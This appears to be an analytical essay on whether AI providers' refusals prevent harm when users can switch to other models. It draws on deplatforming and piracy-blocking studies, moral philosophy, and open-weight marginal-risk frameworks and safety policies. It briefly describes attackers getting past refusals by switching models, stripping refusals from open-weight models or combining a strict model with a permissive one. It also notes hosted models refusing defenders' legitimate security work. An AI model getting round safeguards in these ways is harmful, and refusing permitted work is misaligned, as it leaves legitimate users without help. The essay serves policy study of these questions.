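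Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, followed users to one of those sites, an unmoderated copy of Reddit called Voat. They compared FatPeopleHate with GreatAwakening, a QAnon conspiracy forum that Reddit banned in 2018. To estimate how many users moved, they looked at the increase in people joining Voat after each ban and at usernames that appeared on both sites.

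| After the ban | FatPeopleHate (70,739 users) | GreatAwakening (24,569 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit and did not join Voat | 65% | 30% |
| Used both sites | about 15% | just under 30% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 4% | 20% |
| Left Reddit and did not join Voat | about 16% | just over 20% |

About one in five FatPeopleHate users joined Voat, compared with nearly half of GreatAwakening's. Both groups had the same substitute, so its availability can't explain the difference. Monti and colleagues suggest that FatPeopleHate was a casual pastime for many of its users, while the conspiracy theory was part of how GreatAwakening's members saw themselves.

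Most people who moved posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, but a larger share of their posts was toxic. The toxic share rose from 28% to 36% for GreatAwakening and from 25% to 35% for FatPeopleHate. A small group of very active GreatAwakening users became even more active after leaving Reddit and drove much of the new forum's growth.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. The_Donald supported Donald Trump, and Incels was for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Between the 120 days before each move and the 120 days after, daily posts fell by about 55% for The_Donald and 73% for Incels, and both communities attracted fewer new members.

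The average member posted more on the new sites because the keenest members were the ones who moved. People whose usernames the researchers found both before and after the move typically posted less, by 43% in The_Donald's case and 31% in Incels'. Among those who had posted most on Reddit, activity fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. This seems to contradict the finding about GreatAwakening's most active users, but part of the fall would probably have happened without a ban, because people who post unusually often in one period tend to post less in the next.

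The_Donald's members also became more hostile, while members of Incels changed little. In posts about The_Donald's usual targets, such as Democrats, the toxic share rose by 42%. If that applied to all posts, a 55% fall in posting would still leave 36% fewer toxic posts than before. Harm may not have fallen by the same amount, since a small, angry group might be more dangerous than a large, casual one. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say they can't settle this from what people post.

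A ban can also affect existing users of the site that banned users move to. Before September 2018, the average toxicity score in Voat's general forums rose from 0.12 to 0.25 as people arrived from Reddit, according to *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025). It then levelled off. Users may also move more than once. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) notes that QAnon followers later moved from Voat to another site, Poal.

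### Blocking piracy websites

Refusals are perhaps most like the blocking of piracy websites. British courts ordered internet providers to block such sites in several rounds, but the pirated films stayed on the internet. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared three rounds using records from a company that tracks volunteers' online activity. Every customer of the main providers faced the same blocks, so the study compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all.

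| Date | Sites blocked | Visits to other piracy sites | Visits to legal streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | Rose | No lasting change |
| November 2013 | 19 | Fell for file-hosting sites, but not for file-sharing (torrent) sites | Up 8% |
| November 2014 | 53 | Fell | Up 7–12% |

The legal streaming figures cover people who had used the blocked sites. When the courts blocked only The Pirate Bay, its users went to other piracy sites or bypassed the block with a VPN, software that makes a computer appear to be in another country. Blocking many sites at once worked better, even though other piracy sites remained available.

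Danaher and colleagues considered whether the larger blocks had an effect because they made films harder to find or because they frightened people by suggesting that the authorities had become serious about piracy. Inconvenience is the likelier explanation, because fear should have reduced visits to all kinds of piracy site in 2013. Only visits to file-hosting sites fell, and many people reached those through pages of links that the courts had blocked.

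Blocks also differ from removing the films themselves. An earlier study found that digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5–8.5% after the 2012 shutdown of Megaupload, which stored huge numbers of pirated files. After the closure of Kino.to, a popular German site that only linked to films, people used other piracy sites and new linking sites appeared. One AI provider's refusal is more like the closure of Kino.to, because the other models are still available.

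The effects of blocking were modest, with a 7–12% increase meaning about one extra visit to a legal streaming site every four to six months per affected person. The data covered only three months after each round, so people may have found new piracy sites later. The 2012 and 2013 results cover only ten groups of users, and a stricter statistical test weakened the evidence for the 2013 increase in legal streaming. The research centre behind the study receives money from the film industry, but Danaher told TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* that the centre guarantees the right to publish any results.

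### What makes people move

In all three fields, some people found substitutes, but many didn't look for any. How many switched depended on how much effort switching took, how badly they wanted to continue, which alternatives they already knew about, and how many outlets closed at once.

A little extra effort can be enough to stop people who don't care very much. Most of FatPeopleHate's users never joined Voat, though joining a website is easy. This suggests that a refusal would stop some of the people who ask a chatbot for something harmful out of curiosity or anger. Someone with a plan is more like a GreatAwakening member. But even determined people may not switch immediately. The attacker in the Talos logs argued with the first model before leaving it.

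Switching takes much less effort for users who already know of an alternative. The Pirate Bay's users could go to other piracy sites they knew, and at least a quarter of weekly AI users in the United States use both ChatGPT and Gemini. If both refuse, a user has to look for a less familiar model and decide whether to trust it.

The piracy results also suggest that providers' refusals can together prevent some harm even if one provider still complies. In the example of providers A, B and C, the first two refusals prevented no harm because every user was willing to try all three. Danaher and colleagues found that people give up sooner. If some of a chatbot's users stop after one refusal and others after two, each additional provider that refuses prevents some harm.

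### Why AI may be different

The figures from these fields are a poor guide to the switching rate for AI. A burglar who moves to a new neighbourhood has to learn which houses are empty and how to get away, while someone who moves to a new chatbot can paste in the same question. A single search will find an uncensored model, which the person can then use for every later request, so the effort of switching may reduce harm only the first time.

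People also visit a forum because other people are there, so when a Reddit community moves, each member who stays behind makes the new site less attractive to the rest. A local model works just as well if nobody else uses it. The film viewers had a legal alternative, Netflix, that gave them much of what they wanted. A person who wants to steal from a company has no such alternative, though a legitimate security researcher may be able to get verified access.

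The biggest problem is that the crime studies count burglaries, which are all roughly as bad as each other, whereas a few skilled attackers may cause most of the harm from AI. The finding that 4% of FatPeopleHate users left Reddit for Voat would be reassuring about ordinary nuisances but not about attacks on hospitals, because the 4% could include the most dangerous people.

For harms that require planning and skill, a provider should therefore assume that most people capable of causing them will look for another model. Whether refusing is still worthwhile depends mainly on how good that model is. For impulsive harms, such as making a fake nude image of a classmate, the other fields give more reason to expect some people to give up when refused.

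### "If I don't, someone else will"

The displacement argument also has a moral form. A provider might admit that helping with a crime is bad, but say it does nothing wrong by answering because another model would have answered anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Glover noted that most people don't take the excuse very seriously, but that anyone who judges actions only by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

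In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. On the next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every villager. The villagers go just as hungry, but now each bandit can claim that nobody notices a single missing bean. Glover answers with a principle of divisibility, which holds that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total, so each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the hunger.

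The principle applies to harms that build up gradually. If several models write a large number of scam emails, each provider is responsible for its share, even if no victim would have noticed had one model refused. The principle doesn't apply when harm occurs only past a threshold and one contribution is enough to reach it. If a poisoner can get complete instructions from one model, a second copy from another adds no further harm to divide among the providers.

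According to *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, Glover also worried that people could excuse terrible behaviour with bad arguments that it makes no difference, so he considered whether the idea should be kept from the public. AI companies face the same temptation. A provider that would gain customers by answering has a reason to overestimate how good its competitors' models are, so it should have to show that the substitute is as useful.

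In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Each could say that the victim would have died anyway, yet together they have killed someone. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. By this reasoning, providers A, B and C can't all excuse themselves by saying that the user would have gone to one of the others. The argument is less helpful to a provider deciding what to do about an uncensored model that people have already downloaded. The provider could refuse in order to stay out of the group that does harm, but this wouldn't make the victim any safer.

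*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) defends judging acts by their consequences, and argues that people seldom know that their own act will make no difference. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time 25 are sold. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order, so each chicken bought leads to one more being ordered on average. Similarly, a provider doesn't know which refused users would find another model. If one in twenty wouldn't find one, and the others would find a perfect substitute, answering everyone causes on average 5% of the harm it would cause if no other model were available. This is the same calculation as the refusal formula. The argument gives the provider no reason to refuse someone who it knows has an equally good model open in another window.

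Another reply appeals to the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do, rather than to consequences. The philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If George turns it down, the job will go to someone who will do the research more eagerly. In the formula, *q* is above 1 and refusing makes things worse. Williams objected that a theory that simply tells George to take the job ignores this responsibility.

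A provider could refuse for the same reason, even if it expected to prevent nothing. Few people would excuse a company whose model helped plan a murder on the grounds that a rival's model would have helped too. But this reason is weaker when the purpose of a request is unclear. If the same request usually comes from nurses or security engineers, the provider is also responsible for the people it wrongly turns away.

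## Marginal risk assessment for open-weight models and what it implies for refusals

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the harm the release would add beyond what people can already do. A developer needs to know this before publishing the weights. A provider that refuses requests has a related question, which is how much harm its refusals prevent when people can use another model, such as the one being released.

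The refusal formula connects a model release's marginal risk to the harm that refusals prevent. Suppose that 5% of a provider's refused requests get an answer from it anyway (*b* = 0.05), that users take 60% elsewhere (*s* = 0.6), and that the best substitute has a relative usefulness of 0.3. The refusals then prevent 77% of the harm. If a new open-weight model raises the relative usefulness to 0.5, they prevent only 65%. The release has added harm equal to 12% of *h*, which is the switching rate multiplied by the rise in relative usefulness. But if the provider had been answering these requests, its users would have had no reason to switch, and the release would have added no harm through them.

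### The six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a six-step method for assessing marginal risk, based on how computer-security specialists analyse threats. One of its examples is an attacker who uses an open-weight model to search software for flaws automatically. The last column gives the paper's assessment in February 2024.

| Step | What the assessor has to establish | Automated search for flaws |
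|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who might do what, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How serious the problem is without open-weight models | Already serious, because attackers have long had automated tools, some of them free |
| 3. Existing defences | What protects people now | Layers of security, defenders' own searches, and rewards for reporting flaws |
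| 4. Evidence of added risk | What open-weight models add to steps 2 and 3 | No known case of successful malicious use |
| 5. Ease of defence | How defences could adapt | Defenders can use the same models, and have better access to their own systems |
| 6. Uncertainty | What the conclusion depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and invest in using them |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but some entries in their table are now out of date. The attacker in the Talos logs used an uncensored model to find flaws in real apps, so the entry for step 4 would now be different. The assumption in step 6 has only partly held. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, but Hugging Face's staff found during an investigation that hosted models refused much of their work. A developer who released a model based on the old table can't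 withdraw the model after the table is revised.

The same steps led to the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images of real people. People made such images before AI, but making a convincing one in Photoshop took skill. Open-weight image models let people without that skill produce pictures of a particular person, sometimes on a phone. A hosted image service can enforce limits, but users of an open-weight model can easily get round them. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and defence difficult. They thought it was too late to stop the general models from spreading, but still feasible to act against versions tailored to making these images and against sites that distribute them.

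Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different danger, and found six incomplete. Four of the seven, on phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons, had no evidence of added risk. The biology study, for example, showed that open-weight models could give accurate information about viruses that might cause a pandemic, but much of that information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't establish by itself that open-weight models add risk.

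The researchers who proposed marginal risk assessment acknowledge that it doesn't weigh the added risk of releasing a model against the benefits, so it can't settle whether to release one. They also acknowledge that it covers only dangers someone has already thought of.

### Use by governments

The US government adopted the idea within months. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, reviewed open-weight models in 2024 under an executive order on AI. NTIA's *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

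- The risk is greater with published weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models people can already download.

NTIA wanted to avoid stricter rules for open-weight models than for equally risky alternatives. But it warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another. It also said that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction may arrive only after release. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict the release of model weights for now.

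The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that governments and developers should judge openness by its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more guarded. It calls this approach complex in practice because it is hard to estimate how a model will change risk after its release, and it warns that small increases in risk can add up.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

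Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI considered two questions, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether attackers could train the model to reach "High" capability, the lower of two danger levels in OpenAI's safety policy, in biology and chemistry or in hacking. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

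In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of gpt-oss as an attacker might. They trained one on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and the other on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Both versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High capability level. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to biological capability but did not advance it substantially. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well.

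The first question sets an absolute limit, so a model that reached High would fail it even if a rival had already published something equally dangerous. The same model would pass the second question, because that limit is relative to what others have already released. OpenAI also didn't count the model's trained refusals as a safeguard, since it tested what attackers could do once they had trained the model for harm. That is the right approach for a model whose refusals people can remove, and it means that a developer can't make a dangerous open-weight model acceptable by training it to refuse.

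Because marginal risk is assessed relative to existing models, OpenAI's release of gpt-oss also gave the next developer another point of comparison for its own model.

### Which models to compare with

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework recommends that the amount of testing depend on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive tests and an outside audit. One that equals them should go through standard tests, and one well below them needs only simplified checks.

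Tse and colleagues then sort releases into three zones. Developers can publish a model in the green zone with documentation and basic safety practices. In the yellow zone they should restrict access or release the model in stages, and in the red zone they should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues use a lower threshold for danger than they would for hosted models because no company can monitor a downloaded copy. Much as OpenAI did, they assess what the model could do after a well-resourced attacker modified it.

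But comparing a new open-weight model with closed models can understate what it adds for people the closed models refuse. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored well below the best closed models but much higher than Kimi K3, an open-weight model released a month earlier. (Different testers ran the two open-weight models, so the comparison is rough.) Attackers who could use only open-weight models therefore gained a great deal from GLM-5.3, while those already getting help from a closed model gained nothing.

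The right comparison depends on whether providers of hosted models refuse the task. If they do, the developer of an open-weight model should compare it with the best model people can already download. Zhipu helped write the guidance and benefits from it, because its models are usually less capable than closed ones.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Hosted providers make similar comparisons. Leading developers publish safety policies listing the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards each requires. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of 13 such policies took rivals' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. The clauses about rivals concern severe dangers such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, not everyday refusals.

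OpenAI has the clearest marginal risk clause, in section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework, version 2. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and conclude that lowering them "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared in April 2025. It is still in force. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

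Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, it promised to press the US government for regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026).

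Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a commitment for when Anthropic is ahead. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk. The commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every leading company adopted this rule and none had a significant lead, it would not require any of them to delay. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

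Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, said that some protections work "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". Stelling and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that, unlike version 2.0, it also let the company consider risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to deploy a model. Google DeepMind has since moved to version 3.1. Under its February 2025 policy, Amazon considers whether a model gives more help than "other publicly available research or existing tools", which could include rivals' models.

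### When a rival's release is a good reason

Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for a company to lower its safeguards against misuse without adding to the risk, supposing that the rival's model is equally capable. People with harmful aims must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. In the formula, this amounts to assuming that everyone switches and loses nothing by it. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, citing the experiment in which Jones and colleagues combined a strict model with a permissive one.

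Even equal capability is hard to establish. A company that looked only at tests of finding known flaws would conclude that GLM-5.3 had caught up with GPT-5.6 Sol, though GLM-5.3 was far behind at building working exploits. On these results, OpenAI might be able to show that helping people find known flaws adds little to the risk, but it could not show the same for helping them build exploits. Applying a clause to hacking as a whole would obscure this difference.

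OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival is also weak when the rival's model is open-weight. A downloaded model with its refusals removed has no safeguards left, so almost any filter would make a hosted model more protective. The main constraint on OpenAI therefore has to be the condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully.

A rival's carelessness is a poor excuse for harms other than misuse. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, so a second careless chatbot puts more people at risk, whatever the first one does.

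### The moving baseline

The main objection to marginal risk assessment is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose ten open-weight models come out one after another, and each raises the risk 5% above the level left by the one before. No single developer has added much, but together the ten releases have raised the risk by 63%.

(The 5% is an invented figure, and the sum works only if each model goes a little further than the one before. Ten nearly identical models might add 5% in total.)

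In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call judging each open-weight release against the previous one a "slippery slope". They accept that comparing models is useful, but not as the only test, because nobody can withdraw published weights the way a provider can withdraw a closed model. Williams and colleagues expect the same gradual rise in risk among hosted providers. They also describe a faster version, in which one company drops its safeguards and several others follow to avoid a commercial disadvantage.

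Safety policies have been getting weaker. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' policies and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. Three quarters of them weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. When companies published accounts of their revisions, those accounts did not clearly identify 64% of all significant changes, including new commitments. Language models did much of the coding of the changes, and the study doesn't show how many were responses to rivals.

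### Replies to the objection

One reply is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about saying which they use. In the example of the ten releases, suppose developers withhold any model that would raise the risk more than 20% above its original level. The third release brings the risk to 116, and the fourth would bring it to 122, so the fourth developer withholds its model.

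A fixed baseline, however, measures the total increase in risk rather than the effect of one more release. If all ten models are already public and an eleventh is identical to the tenth, total risk is still 63% above the starting point, but blocking the eleventh would prevent almost nothing. A government that wants to know how much risk has grown needs the fixed baseline, while a developer that wants to know what its own release will change needs the current one. Reporting both would show when small increases from individual releases had added up to a large one.

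Absolute limits avoid the comparison. OpenAI applied one in its first question about gpt-oss, and the red lines that Tse and colleagues use are also absolute limits. Such a limit works only as long as the developer keeps it. Zhu records that Google DeepMind once defined a danger level as a substantial acceleration in AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version replaced the number and dates with "from historical rates". Meta's policy used to rule out releasing a high-risk model, but now allows deployment if safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level.

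The third reply is to keep a running total. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether capability growth across releases should change the threshold for the next one. A developer can do this for its own models, but the ten releases in the example could come from ten companies. Someone would then have to add up the increases and decide who may use what remains of the allowance. If the total allowed increase were 20%, the first three developers would use up most of it, and the fourth could fairly object that its model was no more dangerous than theirs.

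### How each side cites the other

Developers of open-weight models and hosted providers can each cite the other's lack of caution to argue that their own would be pointless. A developer can argue that publishing a model adds little risk because people can already get the same help from hosted models, and a hosted provider can argue that refusing achieves little because open-weight models already offer that help.

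In a hypothetical example, one provider and one developer have equally good models, and every refused user is willing to switch. People could do 10 units of harm without either model and 100 units with one of them.

| | Developer publishes the weights | Developer holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Provider answers | 100 | 100 |
| Provider refuses | 100 | 10 |

Neither the provider's refusal nor the developer's decision to withhold the weights prevents any harm on its own. Both companies have calculated correctly, but they would prevent 90 units of harm if both were cautious. Providers A, B and C face the same problem, except that here one of the decisions, publishing the weights, is permanent.

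The documents contain both halves of this argument, although no company is known to have relied on both. Tse and colleagues write that a release adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, and they count proprietary models among the alternatives. Microsoft's policy of February 2025, since replaced, made the reverse comparison, between its own models and "currently available open-weights models". David Sacks makes the providers' argument more bluntly, saying American models need no limits on tasks that Chinese ones will do.

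The argument is weaker if the hosted model is better than the published one. Suppose the published model adds only 40% as much harm as the hosted one would. If the provider refuses after the release, total harm is 46 units instead of 100, so the refusal still prevents 54. The developer's caution still prevents no harm as long as the provider answers. A hosted provider with a clear lead therefore has a good reason to refuse whatever the developer does, and its refusal also allows the developer's caution to prevent harm.

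Downloaded models are permanent, so a provider can rely on them as a comparison when deciding what to refuse. Hosted models are a less reliable comparison for a developer deciding whether to publish weights, because their providers could change policies next week and can monitor and close accounts. The developer can't take back published weights, so a stricter policy adopted afterwards would come too late to do much good. The developer should therefore compare its model with those people have already downloaded, as NTIA's third condition requires, and not with hosted models that answer today.

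### What shared standards and laws could change

A rule that bound both companies in the example would lead them to the outcome in the table where both are cautious, because each could count on the other to comply. A less ambitious standard could still help by requiring every developer to use the same baseline and to publish its evidence when it claims that a rival's model is equally dangerous.

Current rules mostly require disclosure. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish their safety policies and, within 30 days of a significant change, to publish the new version with a justification. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to send updates to the EU's AI Office. Zhu argues that developers should also have to list every change. That would make gradual weakening easier to see but wouldn't prevent it.

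The EU code goes further on testing. According to Tse and colleagues, it requires developers of open models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. Williams and colleagues think the code lets companies compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to protect their weights from theft. That is reasonable, since nobody needs to steal a model if they can download a comparable one. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may use the same comparison to relax safeguards against misuse.

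Courts could also reject the excuse that someone else would have helped. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable. A company that recognised a danger and then weakened its safeguards because a rival did would find it especially hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

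No law can recall the copies people already have. If GLM-5.3 does a task as well as the best hosted models, a new rule would come too late to stop a determined user from switching to it after a refusal. A rule could do more about harder tasks. If no stronger open-weight model appeared, the gap between hosted and open-weight models, now several months, would widen as the hosted ones improved. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into AISI's hardest simulated network and GLM-5.3 probably can't, so refusals to help with attacks like that could stay useful for much longer. They might still lose some of their value, because people can continue to train a model they have downloaded, though most users have far fewer resources for this than a developer such as Zhipu.

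The rule would also have to cover every developer that can publish a strong model. Many of the leading open-weight models come from China, where American and European regulators have limited power, and one capable developer not covered by the rule could raise *q* for everybody. Zhipu's part in writing the November guidance shows some interest in common standards, but the guidance is voluntary.

Laws can still affect how easily people use existing copies. NTIA points out that large models often run in commercial data centres, where legal demands to take them down are more likely to work. A government could ban companies in its territory from selling access to an uncensored GLM-5.3. That would stop some casual users, but not people who can run the model privately or rent servers abroad.

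Restricting future releases would also limit legitimate users. If a law had kept GLM-5.2 unpublished, Hugging Face's staff would have had fewer options. Staged release is a compromise in which the developer gives security teams and researchers access first and publishes the weights later. Zhipu did this with GLM-5.3, with an early-access period of two weeks. A longer period that applied to every developer would give defenders more time, and no developer would lose customers to a rival that skipped the wait.
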